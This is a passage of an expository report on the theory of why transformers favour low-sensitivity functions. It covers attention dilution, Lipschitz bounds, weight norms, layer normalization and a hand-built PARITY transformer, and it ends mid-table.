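# Low sensitivity, flat minima and input robustness in trained transformers

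## Sensitivity to inputs, sharpness in parameters, and the claim that links them

A transformer is a neural network that computes a prediction from a sequence of symbols, such as words or image patches. Its output depends on its input and on its parameters (or weights), the numbers that training adjusts. Sensitivity concerns the effect of small changes to the input, and sharpness concerns the effect of small changes to the parameters. A line of theory holds that in transformers, lower sensitivity accompanies lower sharpness.

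The theory grew out of a puzzle about PARITY, a very simple function that determines whether a string of bits contains an even number of ones. Chiang and Cholak showed in 2022 that a transformer with hand-set parameters can compute PARITY, yet transformers trained from random parameters on examples have persistent trouble with it when the strings are long. PARITY is also as sensitive as a function can be, since flipping any bit of any string changes the answer.

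The trouble seems to be part of a broader bias toward low-sensitivity functions. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained transformers and LSTMs (an older kind of network that processes a sequence one symbol at a time) on 40-bit strings with random labels. Both fitted the training data perfectly, but the transformers consistently learned functions of lower sensitivity than the LSTMs did. The researchers did not find this pattern on two collections of film reviews, so the theory primarily has to explain a result about bit strings.

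### The parts of a transformer

*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) compactly defines the model that the theory studies. Its input is a string of bits followed by an end marker. Each unit of input is called a token. A token is a single bit in this model, a word or part of a word in a language model, and a square patch in an image model. The model represents each token by a vector of $d$ numbers and adds a positional encoding, a second vector that depends only on the token's position. Attention by itself ignores order, so without positional encodings this model could not distinguish 100 from 001.

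The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. For every pair of positions $i$ and $j$, an attention head multiplies the vector at $i$ by one matrix and the vector at $j$ by another, and takes the inner product of the results as a score $a_{ij}$. A function known as softmax turns the scores into weights:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(a_{ij})}{\sum_{s} \exp(a_{is})}$$

These weights are positive and add up to one, so position $i$ receives a weighted average over all positions, $\sum_j w_{ij} V y_j$, where $y_j$ is the vector at position $j$ and $V$ is a third matrix. A layer usually has several heads, each with its own matrices, and adds up their results.

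The vector then passes through a small feed-forward network, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which multiplies it by a matrix, adds a constant vector, replaces negative entries with zero and multiplies by a second matrix. The layer adds the result to the vector that entered it. Because of this addition, called the residual connection, a layer adjusts the earlier vector instead of replacing it.

Last comes layer normalization, which centres a vector and divides it by its standard deviation:

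$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v) = \frac{v - \mathrm{mean}(v)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(v) + \varepsilon}}$$

Here $\sigma^2(v)$ is the variance of the entries of $v$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. This step multiplies the centred vector by the normalization factor $1/\sqrt{\sigma^2(v)+\varepsilon}$, which is large when the entries are nearly equal. The factor has no upper limit when $\varepsilon = 0$, but with the common setting $\varepsilon = 0.00001$ it cannot exceed about 316. Designs differ in where they place this step. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, whose theorems much of the theory relies on, put it after the MLP and note that the placement does not affect their results as long as the step occurs at least once.

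After the final layer, the model outputs a weighted sum of the entries of the last position's vector. For a yes/no question, a positive output counts as yes and a negative one as no. Kövér and colleagues also require the output to be at least a fixed distance from zero, because a model may classify every string correctly while its confidence shrinks as the strings get longer.

### Sensitivity, with four examples

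For a function that gives a yes or a no for every string of $n$ bits, the sensitivity at an input is the number of single-bit flips that change the output. The average sensitivity is the mean of that number over all $2^n$ strings. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell and Tan, 2012) obtains the same quantity by adding up the influences of all $n$ bits, where the influence of a bit is the share of strings on which flipping it changes the output.

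Besides PARITY, this literature uses three functions as examples throughout. MAJORITY outputs yes when ones outnumber zeros, FIRST outputs the first bit, and MEAN outputs the average of the bits.

With three bits there are only eight strings, so one can compute the average sensitivity by hand. For PARITY, every string has sensitivity 3, so the average is 3. For FIRST, only flipping the first bit changes the output, so the average is 1. For MAJORITY, the strings 000 and 111 have sensitivity 0 because no single flip changes the majority. Each of the other six strings has two matching bits, and flipping either of them changes the majority (001 becomes 101 or 011), so these strings have sensitivity 2. The average is 12/8, or 1.5.

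MEAN is not a yes/no function, so counting flips will not do. Hahn and Rofin write bits as $+1$ and $-1$ and use a definition that covers both cases:

$$s(x,f) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| f(x) - f(x^{\oplus i}) \right|^2$$

where $x^{\oplus i}$ is the string $x$ with its $i$-th bit flipped. A yes/no output that changes moves from $-1$ to $+1$, a distance of 2, and the factor of one quarter makes this count as exactly one. (Where outputs are 0 and 1, as in the work of Kövér and colleagues, no such factor is necessary.) On three bits a flip shifts MEAN by 2/3 and so contributes 1/9, which gives a sensitivity of 1/3 at every string.

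What matters for the theory is how these numbers grow with the length of the input.

| Function | 3 bits | $n$ bits | 101 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | 3 | $n$ | 101 |
| MAJORITY | 1.5 | about $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$ | about 8 |
| FIRST | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MEAN | 1/3 | $1/n$ | about 0.01 |

The entry for MAJORITY follows from an exercise in O'Donnell's (2021) textbook on Boolean functions. When $n$ is odd, a bit can decide the majority only if the other $n-1$ bits tie. The chance of a tie is close to $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$, and summing over $n$ bits gives the square root in the table.

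Average sensitivity can hide a very uneven distribution across strings. With 101 bits, MAJORITY has sensitivity 51 on the roughly 16% of strings where the counts of ones and zeros differ by one, and sensitivity 0 on the rest. FIRST has sensitivity 1 on every string. Kövér and colleagues call the number of strings at each sensitivity level the sensitivity profile. They give the exact maximum sensitivity for MAJORITY as $\lfloor n/2 \rfloor + 1$. Hahn and Rofin give it as $n$, an error that does not affect the rate of growth.

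### Sensitivity as average degree

There is a second way to arrive at average sensitivity, and it explains why low sensitivity is a reasonable meaning for "simple". Write each one as $-1$ and each zero as $+1$. The parity of any group of bits is then just their product, and every function of $n$ bits is a weighted sum of such products in exactly one way. For MAJORITY on three bits, with the output in the same code, O'Donnell and Tan give

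$$\tfrac{1}{2}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_3 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_1x_2x_3.$$

The weights in this sum are the function's Fourier coefficients, and the number of bits in a product is its degree. If $\lambda_P$ stands for the coefficient of the product over a group $P$ of $|P|$ bits, then

$$\text{average sensitivity of } f = \sum_{P} \lambda_P^2 \, |P|.$$

Average sensitivity is the sum of the squared coefficients, each multiplied by the number of bits in its product. In the example, the three single bits contribute 1/4 each and the triple product contributes 3/4, which again makes 1.5. For a yes/no function the squared coefficients sum to one, so average sensitivity is the average degree of the products, weighted by their squared coefficients. It is low when most of the weight is on products of few bits. Hahn and Rofin use this identity to connect their results to an earlier experimental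 finding by Abbe and colleagues that transformers tend towards low-degree functions when they generalize to unseen inputs.

### Ways of disturbing an input

Average sensitivity divided by $n$ is the probability that flipping one randomly chosen bit in a randomly chosen string changes the output.

Noise stability measures how well a function's outputs agree before and after random noise that can flip any of the bits. For light noise it gives much the same information as average sensitivity. If every bit flips independently with probability $1/n$, a result in O'Donnell's textbook shows that the chance of a changed output is between 0.43 and 1 times the average sensitivity divided by $n$. Under heavier noise the four examples diverge. When each bit of a long string flips with probability 5%, the output of FIRST changes 5% of the time and that of MAJORITY about 14% of the time. The output of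 PARITY changes half the time, so guessing the old output from the new one is no better than a coin toss.

Images and text have no bits to flip in this sense. In *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025) therefore add random noise to one image patch or one token at a time and record how often the prediction changes. This measure is called token-noise sensitivity in this report.

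Common corruptions are the kinds of damage that real data suffer, such as blur, fog or heavy compression in a photograph. They usually affect the whole image and have a structure that independent noise lacks. Researchers often test robustness to them with CIFAR-10-C, a standard set of small photographs with such damage applied at several strengths.

An adversarial perturbation is the most harmful change an attacker can find within a budget, such as one flipped bit or a tiny change to each pixel. The examples above show how little average sensitivity reveals about such attacks. An attacker who may flip one bit succeeds against FIRST on every string, although FIRST has an average sensitivity of only 1. Against MAJORITY on 101 bits, the same attacker succeeds on about 16% of strings, although the average sensitivity is eight times as high. Calling a model "robust" therefore means little until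 one knows which kind of disturbance the term refers to.

### Disturbing the parameters instead

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are on the training examples. Most of the theory uses mean squared error as the loss. The loss landscape is the surface formed by plotting the loss as a height above a space with one dimension for each parameter. Gradient descent, the usual training method, moves through this landscape in small downhill steps. A minimum is a point from which no small step leads lower. It is flat if the loss stays low for some distance around it, and sharp if the loss climbs steeply nearby.

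There are several measures of sharpness. The one in the central theorem of Hahn and Rofin is average-direction sharpness. Let $T_\theta(x)$ be the output of a transformer with parameters $\theta$ on input $x$. Then

$$L_{\rho,n} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{\|\Delta\|=\rho}\left( T_{\theta+\Delta}(x) - T_\theta(x) \right)^2.$$

Sharpness here is the squared change in output when the parameter vector moves a distance $\rho$ in a random direction $\Delta$, averaged over directions and over all strings of length $n$. This definition uses the change in output rather than the loss, but the two are equal if the model fits its target function exactly, because the squared change in output is then the error that the perturbation introduces. A lower bound on this average also implies a lower bound on sharpness in the worst direction. The parameter vector excludes the positional encodings, whose number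 grows with input length, so that comparisons between lengths stay fair.

Sensitivity to changes in the input is easy to confuse with sharpness, which concerns changes to the parameters. Consider a toy model with two parameters and the output $a \cdot b \cdot x$. It returns its input both when $a = b = 1$ and when $a = 100$ and $b = 0.01$, so the two versions respond identically to any change in $x$. But a small random change to the parameters disturbs the output of the second version far more. For small $\rho$, its average-direction sharpness is about 5,000 times that of the first. Models that compute the same function therefore have the same sensitivity but can differ greatly in sharpness. This makes it a substantial claim that a sensitive function forces sharpness, because proving it requires showing that no flat setting of the parameters computes that function.

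### The argument as four claims

With these terms in place, the argument from architecture to robustness comes apart into four claims:

1. To compute a highly sensitive function of a long input, a transformer needs large weights or large normalization factors.
2. Parameter settings that compute such a function are sharp.
3. Among the settings that fit the training data, training tends to arrive at flatter ones.
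4. A model with low sensitivity is robust to disturbed inputs.

Proving the claim that large weights or factors are necessary requires an upper bound on how much a single token can change the output when both are moderate. On long inputs, that bound must be smaller than the change the function requires. One transformer that computed PARITY at every length with moderate weights and factors would refute the claim. Hahn and Rofin prove a version of the claim for average sensitivity.

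The toy model shows that a proof about sharpness has to cover every parameter setting that computes the function. Hahn and Rofin also prove a version of this, in the limit of very long inputs. This leaves open how sharp the minima are at the input lengths used in training, and whether they are sharp enough to affect an optimizer with a finite step size.

The claim about training requires further assumptions, because the shape of a loss landscape does not by itself determine where a training run ends. First, the training data must be consistent with more than one function. If they fix the output on every string, there is only one function to learn, however sharp its minima. Second, the optimizer must favour flat regions strongly enough to affect which function it ends with. Hahn and Rofin draw the conclusion about training only "to the extent that" gradient-based methods find flatter minima,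 and they list the absence of results on training dynamics as a limitation. Two years later, Kövér and colleagues wrote that a precise connection between sensitivity and what optimization can find was still missing.

The link between low sensitivity and robustness depends largely on whether sensitivity was measured for the same kind of disturbance the model needs to withstand. Low sensitivity must also come with accuracy, because a model that gives the same answer to every input has zero sensitivity but is useless. If the link is causal, reducing sensitivity should increase robustness. Vasudeva and colleagues report evidence of this for common corruptions, but adversarial perturbations are a separate question.

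None of the four depends on all the others. In particular, a trained transformer could have low sensitivity, and be robust because of it, even if flatness played no part in producing that low sensitivity. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that transformers with random parameters already tend to compute low-sensitivity functions, and a model that starts out that way may not move far during training.

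## Why attention dilutes a single token, and how large weights counteract it

Changing one of $n$ numbers moves their average by an amount of order $1/n$. Attention computes weighted averages, so on a long input a single token has little effect at other positions unless a head gives it an unusually large attention weight. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved a formal version of this for transformers without layer normalization. The claim that sensitive functions need large weights builds on this result.

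### Dilution in one layer

Suppose every score $a_{ij}$ lies between $-A$ and $A$. An attention weight is largest when its own score is $A$ and the other $n-1$ scores are all $-A$, so

$$w_{ij} \le \frac{e^{A}}{e^{A} + (n-1)e^{-A}} \le \frac{e^{2A}}{n-1}.$$

Flipping the token at position $q$ affects the head's output at another position $i$ in two ways. First, it changes the vector that the head takes in from $q$, which is weighted by $w_{iq}$. Second, it changes the score $a_{iq}$, which moves the attention weight on $q$ from $w$ to $w'$ and rescales the other weights so that the total stays at one. The absolute changes in the weights sum to $2|w - w'|$. Since neither $w$ nor $w'$ can exceed $e^{2A}/(n-1)$, the whole effect is of order $1/n$ as long as $A$ stays fixed.

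For example, an attention head might average bits written as $+1$ and $-1$, with scores that depend only on position. If one position's score is higher by $g$ than those of the other $n - 1$ positions, which all have equal scores, its bit has attention weight $e^g/(e^g + n - 1)$. Flipping that bit changes the output by twice this weight. The output lies between $-1$ and $1$, so the largest possible change is 2.

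| Gap between the favoured score and the rest | 10 tokens | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.002 |
| 2 (scores of $-1$ and $1$) | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.015 |
| 6 (scores of $-3$ and $3$) | 1.96 | 1.61 | 0.58 |
| $2 \log n$ | 1.83 | 1.98 | 2.00 |

A fixed gap only delays the decline. With a gap of 6, the effect is still large at 1,000 tokens, but it drops to 0.08 at 10,000.

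### Carrying the effect through the layers

At position $q$, the flip's effect does not shrink with length, because the residual connection carries the changed vector upwards. With bounded scores, later layers pass only a fraction of order $1/n$ of this change to each other position, because the attention weight on $q$ is of order $1/n$. The vectors at the other positions have each changed by only order $1/n$, and averaging these changes does not make them larger. The MLP then multiplies the result by at most a constant.

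Repeating this step for each layer gives Hahn's bound. With $H$ heads per layer and $k$ layers, the change at any position other than $q$ is at most

$$\frac{H^k C^{2k} D}{n}, \qquad C = 2\left(1 + e^{2A} + L\right),$$

where $D$ is the distance between the vectors for the two symbols and $L$ is the most by which the MLP can magnify a change. Hahn's printed proof leaves out the change in the attention weights, but Hahn and Rofin include it in theirs, and the order $1/n$ survives. The argument needs a number of layers that does not grow with the input.

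The constant is very large even for a small model. With two layers, one head, $A = 1$ and $L = 1$, it is about 124,000, so at 1,000 tokens the bound allows a final change 124 times as large as $D$. The theorem describes behavior on sufficiently long inputs, which for this model means well over 100,000 tokens.

On PARITY, two long strings that differ in one bit therefore receive almost the same output, although they need opposite answers. Hahn derives this effect for a next-symbol prediction task in which a string may end only after an even number of ones. As the strings get longer, the model's loss approaches the loss from predicting symbols by their overall frequencies. A recurrent network avoids this problem because it can store the parity so far in its state and flip it whenever it reads a one.

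The theorem limits how confident these transformers can be, but not how accurate, since even a tiny output with the right sign counts as correct. Hahn explains that a stronger result is hard to get because a proof that such transformers cannot evaluate Boolean formulas with perfect accuracy would settle a major open problem in complexity theory. He also points out that for any fixed maximum input length, one can build a transformer that computes PARITY perfectly, but the number of heads or layers, or the size of the weights, must grow with that maximum.

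### How larger weights undo the dilution

The key and query matrices produce the scores, and the limit $A$ grows in proportion to the norm of their product. The factor $e^{2A}$ therefore grows exponentially in that norm, and doubling this product squares the factor. *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* (2025) combines dilution and the effect of large weights in one bound. If the scores have a spread of at most $\delta$, a softmax over $n$ tokens magnifies changes in the scores by at most $e^{\delta}/n$.

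Because of the exponential, a gap that grows like $\log n$ is enough to cancel the $n$ in the denominator. In the last row of the table, the head singles out its token at every length, with a gap of only 4.6 at 10 tokens and 13.8 at 1,000.

FIRST needs such a head, but training on short strings does not push a transformer to develop a gap larger than those strings require. With a gap of 6, the first bit gets more than half of the attention only in strings of up to 404 tokens. On random strings the other bits largely cancel, so the output shrinks as the strings get longer, but its sign stays correct past that length. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, found that transformers which must focus on a single position can fail on strings longer than those they were trained on. They addressed this by multiplying the scores by the logarithm of the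 input length, which turns a fixed gap $g$ into $g \log n$. This also helped machine translation models with longer sentences.

This explains why FIRST is learnable. But if weights that grow like $\log n$ are enough to overcome the bound, the bound no longer distinguishes FIRST, which transformers learn well, from PARITY, which they do not.

### Many tokens at once

In the example above, flipping the bit at position $q$ changes the output by $2w_{iq}$. The attention weights sum to one, so the changes from flipping each of the $n$ bits in turn sum to 2, no matter how large the scores are. Large scores can therefore make a head highly sensitive to one token, but not to every token. FIRST requires sensitivity to only one token, whereas PARITY requires the output to change by 2 whichever bit is flipped.

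The budget can fail when scores depend on the tokens as well as on their positions. Hahn and Rofin give the example of a head that computes OR, which is true if the string contains at least one 1. Ones receive the score $\log n$ and zeros $-\log n$. On a string of all zeros, attention is uniform, and flipping any bit moves nearly all the attention to that bit. The changes in attention weight sum to about $n$ or more over all flips. Any bound that holds for every string must allow for this case, so the exponential dependence on the key-query norm is unavoidable in the worst case.

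Strings like this one are extremely rare, however. Among 10-bit strings, OR has an average sensitivity of about 0.02. Hahn and Rofin use this rarity to prove that in the first layer the budget nearly holds for almost all strings. They take one head and the position that receives its output, and rank all positions by how much attention their location attracts. One bit value, say 1, attracts more attention than the other. In a random string, at least a quarter of the positions ahead of rank $q$ almost always hold a 1, unless $q$ is small. Each of these 1s gets at least as much attention as the token at rank $q$, so that token's attention weight is at most about $4/q$. Summing $4/q$ over all ranks gives about $4 \log n$. The count of ones is unreliable for the top ranks, but there are only on the order of $\log n$ of them, so the proof allows each an attention weight of one.

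For all but a fraction of at most $H/n^2$ of strings, the changes in first-layer attention weights at any position, summed over all $n$ flips, come to at most $136 \log n + 10$. This limit does not depend on the size of the first layer's key-query matrix, so the bound on the whole transformer's sensitivity now has a factor of $\log n$ in place of the factor exponential in that size. The large scores that FIRST needs therefore no longer increase the sensitivity bound, and they no longer help with PARITY either.

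Since attention weights sum to one, the changes can never exceed $2n$ in total, so the bound of $136 \log n + 10$ is an improvement only for inputs longer than about 415 tokens. Hahn and Rofin's experiments on the four functions used strings of 4 to 30 bits, which is too short to test the inequality, but they do test whether the predicted pattern already appears at short lengths.

The exponential remains in higher layers, where every vector can depend on the whole string. The scores may therefore all move together, so the counting argument for random bits fails. The remaining exponential weakens what the theorem requires of PARITY. With the constant $\varepsilon$ in layer normalization held fixed, the remaining constant $C$ in the bound must grow like $n/\log n$, which is about 33 times larger at 1,000 bits than at 10. But $C$ contains the exponential of $4d$ times the key-query norms of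 the higher layers. For vectors of $d = 64$ entries, raising one such norm by 0.014 is enough to increase $C$ that much, so the "large weights" could be weights that hardly grow with input length.

Known constructions use much larger weights than the bound requires. Hahn and Rofin describe a transformer whose lower layers compute the parity divided by $n$ at one position and its negative at another. A further layer multiplies its scores by $n^2$ to amplify this faint signal, so that it attends to one position or the other according to the parity and produces an output close to PARITY. Picking out a single token, by comparison, takes scores of order $\log n$. It is an open question whether the exponential in the bound reflects a real possibility or a weakness of the proof.

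### The Lipschitz constant of attention

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest number $K$ such that moving the input by any distance moves the output by at most $K$ times that distance. This bound holds for every input and every direction, so a small Lipschitz constant is a much stronger guarantee than low average sensitivity.

Ordinary attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large, as Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*. In their argument, each token is a single number and the score between two tokens is their product. Take the tokens 0, 10 and $-10$. The zero token's scores are all zero, so its output is the plain average of the three tokens. Increasing that token slightly shifts attention from $-10$ to 10, and the output changes at a rate equal to the variance of the tokens plus one third,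 or 67. With 100 and $-100$ in place of 10 and $-10$, the rate is 6,667, and it grows without limit as the tokens spread further apart.

*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) shows that a change in the attention scores changes the softmax output by at most half as much. Dot-product attention still has no finite Lipschitz constant, because its scores multiply tokens by each other. Kim and colleagues obtained a finite constant by basing the score on the distance between two vectors and using the same matrix for keys and queries, although their bound grows with the length of the input.

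In practice, layer normalization keeps the inputs to attention within a fixed radius $R$. For such inputs, *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) proves an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of self-attention that is proportional to $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of tokens, and shows that this growth rate is accurate for moderate lengths. For extremely long inputs, a different bound applies, which does not depend on $n$ but grows roughly like the exponential of $R^2$.

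Growth with $\sqrt{n}$ is compatible with dilution by $1/n$ because Castin and colleagues measure the change in all $n$ output vectors together, while the $1/n$ describes the change in each one. If every position attends to the same token, moving that token by one unit can move all $n$ outputs by one unit each, a combined distance of $\sqrt{n}$. With uniform attention, each output moves by $1/n$, a combined distance of $1/\sqrt{n}$. They measured the constant for attention layers in the language models BERT and GPT-2, and found that it grew roughly like $n^{1/4}$ on real text and reached $\sqrt{n}$ on inputs constructed to be as bad as possible.

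How a head distributes its attention therefore affects its sensitivity as much as the size of its weights does. A softmax that splits evenly between two tokens scales small changes in the attention scores by up to one half, the maximum possible, whereas one that spreads evenly over $n$ tokens scales them by at most $1/n$. A softmax that puts all its weight on a single token barely responds to small changes in the scores, even though the head's output then depends entirely on that token. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) uses the attention distribution to derive a tighter local bound on sensitivity and turns it into a penalty that training can minimize.

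### Training with a ceiling on the weights

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) tested more directly how much a transformer needs large weights. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, they capped the norm of every weight matrix after each training step. They also removed layer normalization, altered the attention scores and replaced the residual sum with a weighted average, so that they could combine the worst cases of the network's parts into a Lipschitz bound for the whole. On Shakespeare text, a model with 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy. Its loss was lower than a standard baseline's (1.29 against 1.47), though the baseline used another optimizer and may have been poorly tuned.

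At 145 million parameters, on internet text, the cap began to hurt performance. The table gives next-token prediction accuracy for one capping method.

| Cap on matrix norms | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 | $10^{134}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.2% | 103 |
| 16 | $10^{264}$ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |
| None (ordinary model) | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |

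Raising the cap on the weights from 1 to 8 recovers 15 of the 18 points of lost accuracy, so the modified architecture accounts for little of the loss. Larger weights clearly help on this task, which fits the theory. But this does not show that the model needs them for sensitivity to its input, because capping the weights also restricts the model in many other ways.

A bound of $10^{264}$ is too large to be useful for predicting how a model behaves. It is calculated as if every layer received the input that is worst for it and magnified changes as much as its weights allow. The activations, the numbers inside the network, never exceeded 160 over a batch of 393,000 tokens, which suggests that this worst case does not occur. This evidence is indirect, since small activations do not prove that the model responds only slightly to changed inputs. Newhouse and colleagues tested adversarial perturbations,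 but only on small image classifiers without attention. Of two such networks with the same accuracy of about 45%, the one with a bound of 15 withstood larger attacks than the one with a bound of 7,619.

Later work has not closed the gap for transformers. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales image models with guaranteed robustness to billions of parameters, and it notes that there is no straightforward way to control the Lipschitz constant of attention. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of such models, identifies no transformer with guarantees comparable to those of convolutional networks, an older design for images. It describes Lipschitz transformers as better suited to stabilizing training.

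### Weight decay and the growth of the norm

Most training uses a milder restraint. Weight decay multiplies each weight matrix by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at every step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the decay. If no update has a norm above $\eta$, the norm of the matrix stops growing at the point where

$$\|W\|(1 - \eta\lambda) + \eta = \|W\|,$$

which gives $\|W\| = 1/\lambda$, or 10 for a decay of 0.1. Newhouse and colleagues rely on this with Muon, an optimizer whose updates have a known maximum norm. The more common AdamW offers no such guarantee, so there weight decay discourages large weights without setting a ceiling.

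Even a firm ceiling does little to prevent a head from focusing on one token. With a gap of 20 between scores, the favoured token can hold most of the attention in inputs of more than 400 million tokens. Without a ceiling, weights tend to grow during training, as Merrill and colleagues documented in 2021 for the parameter norm of transformer language models, including T5. Modest growth has a large effect because scores depend on the product of the key and query matrices. If both grow by 73%, a gap of 2 becomes a gap of 6, and the length up to which the favoured token holds most of the attention rises from 8 tokens to 404.

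Weight decay is even less of an obstacle for PARITY than these figures suggest, because the normalization factors rose as the parameter norm fell in Hahn and Rofin's training runs.

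## How layer normalization restores sensitivity, and at what price

Layer normalization lets a transformer counteract dilution without large weights. If flipping one bit changes a vector by an amount of order $1/n$, and the vector's standard deviation is also of order $1/n$, dividing by that standard deviation produces a change that does not shrink as $n$ grows. Hahn's bound does not cover this case, because its proof requires every step outside attention to magnify a change by at most a constant factor.

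The smallest example is a vector with two entries, $s$ and $-s$. Its mean is zero and its standard deviation is $|s|$, so with $\varepsilon = 0$ layer normalization turns it into $(1, -1)$ if $s$ is positive and $(-1, 1)$ if $s$ is negative. The result is the same for $s = 0.5$ and for $s = 0.0000005$. If the sign of $s$ encodes the answer to a yes/no question, layer normalization makes a very weak signal as large as a strong one.

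Chiang and Cholak generalize this to any transformer that answers every string correctly, however small its margin. They add one layer whose MLP cancels every entry of the final vector except two, which hold $s$ and $-s$. With $\varepsilon = 0$, layer normalization gives these two entries a size of $\sqrt{d/2}$ at every input length. The output weights can then scale them up to bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero.

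### A transformer that computes PARITY

The recipe needs a transformer that gets PARITY right in the first place, and Chiang and Cholak built one by hand. It has an extra token at the start of the string, at position 0, where the model gives its answer. Let $n$ be the number of tokens including this one, and let $k$ be the number of ones. The positional encoding of position $i$ contains the fraction $i/n$ and a number that is $+1$ at even positions and $-1$ at odd positions. The model then works in three steps:

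1. An attention head with equal scores everywhere averages over all tokens. This gives every position the fraction of ones, $k/n$, and also the number $1/n$.
2. The MLP at position $i$ compares $i/n$ with $k/n$. It outputs $1/n$ if $i = k$ and 0 otherwise, so it marks the one position whose index equals the number of ones.
3. Two heads in the next layer look for the mark from position 0. One gives odd positions the score $c$ and even positions $-c$, and the other does the reverse. The model subtracts the second head's output from the first's.

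The difference is positive if the marked position is odd, which means that the number of ones is odd. (This reverses the sign convention for PARITY, which makes no difference to the argument.) When $n$ is even, the difference is

$$s = (-1)^{k+1}\,\frac{2\tanh c}{n^2}.$$

For the string 101, $n$ is 4 and $k$ is 2, so the MLP marks position 2 with the value 1/4. With $c = 1$, the heads produce $s = -0.095$. Flipping the last bit gives 100, where $k = 1$ and $s = +0.095$.

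The signal shrinks as $1/n^2$ because the mark has size $1/n$ and each head averages it over $n$ positions. At 100 tokens, $s$ is about 0.00015, and the model assigns the right answer a probability of 0.50004. Chiang and Cholak ran the model on strings of up to 1,000 symbols and found that its accuracy was perfect but its loss approached that of guessing as the strings grew longer.

Layer normalization centres each vector, which could change the sign of a value. To prevent this, the model stores every value together with its negative, so that the mean of each vector is already zero. Layer normalization then only divides by a positive number, which preserves all signs. With the extra layer from the recipe and $\varepsilon = 0$, the loss no longer depends on the length of the string.

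Training does not reach this solution. Chiang and Cholak found that trained transformers fail to learn PARITY, and Hahn and Rofin cite their observation that a small change to one parameter of the hand-built model raises its loss sharply. For example, if the weight that produces $k/n$ is 1% too large, the MLP's target position in a string with 50 ones is 50.5 instead of 50. The MLP then gives positions 50 and 51 half a mark each, and the two heads nearly cancel. In a string with 100 ones, it marks position 101, and the answer is wrong. Random strings of 200 bits have about 100 ones, so this error is enough to spoil most answers at that length. Layer normalization does not help, because it magnifies wrong answers as much as right ones.

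### From the normalization factor to blowup

A flipped bit affects layer normalization in two ways. It changes the centred vector, and it changes the standard deviation by which the step divides. The bound of Hahn and Rofin therefore contains the normalization factor before the flip and the one after it. Let $N(x)$ be the factor on string $x$, and suppose that the vectors entering the step have length at most $R$, with $R > 1$. If a flip of bit $i$ moves the incoming vector by a distance $\delta$, it moves the outgoing vector by at most

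$$2R\,\delta\,\bigl(1 + N(x)\bigr)\bigl(1 + N(x^{\oplus i})\bigr).$$

Every position in every layer has its own normalization factor. Blowup takes the largest one in each layer, adds one for technical reasons, and multiplies the results over all $L$ layers:

$$\mathrm{Blowup}(x) = \prod_{k=1}^{L}\Bigl(1 + \max_{w} N_w^{(k)}(x)\Bigr)$$

where $w$ runs over the positions. If the largest factors in a two-layer model are 9 and 99, its blowup on that string is 1,000. This is an upper limit on magnification, since the largest factors may occur at positions that have nothing to do with the answer.

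### What a sensitive function requires

The first theorem of Hahn and Rofin concerns single strings. For all but a fraction $H/n^2$ of the strings of length $n$,

$$\frac{s(x,f)}{C\sqrt{n\log n}} \;\le\; \mathrm{Blowup}(x)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Blowup}(x^{\oplus i})^2.$$

Here $f$ is the function the transformer computes, $s(x,f)$ is its sensitivity at $x$, $H$ is the number of heads per layer, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. $C$ is the weight-dependent constant from the previous section. It also grows with the largest token vector or positional encoding. The right-hand side is the squared blowup on $x$ plus the average squared blowup on the $n$ strings that differ from $x$ in one bit.

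In the proof, the effect of flipping bit $i$ on the output is at most a constant times $\mathrm{Blowup}(x)\,\mathrm{Blowup}(x^{\oplus i})$ times its effect in the first layer. The first-layer effects of all $n$ flips add up to about $\log n$, but the flips with the largest first-layer effects might also have the largest blowup. The proof allows for this with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, so the bound has $\sqrt{n \log n}$ instead of the $\log n$ in the bound for a fixed $\varepsilon$.

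Averaging over all strings gives the corollary that the rest of the theory builds on:

$$C \cdot \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Blowup}(x)^2\bigr] \;\ge\; \frac{as_n(f)}{\sqrt{n \log n}} - \frac{H}{n}$$

where $as_n(f)$ is the average sensitivity on strings of length $n$ and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all of those strings. The neighbours drop out because every string is a neighbour of exactly $n$ others, so the neighbours' blowups have the same average as the blowups of the strings themselves. The last term covers the few exceptional strings and is negligible for long inputs.

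Therefore, if average sensitivity is large compared with $\sqrt{n\log n}$, either the weights or the blowup must be large. The table gives the ratio of average sensitivity to $\sqrt{n\log n}$ for the four example functions.

| Function | Average sensitivity | Ratio at $n = 100$ | Ratio at $n = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | $n$ | 4.7 | 33 |
| MAJORITY | about $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$ | 0.37 | 0.26 |
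| FIRST | 1 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| MEAN | $1/n$ | 0.0005 | 0.0000003 |

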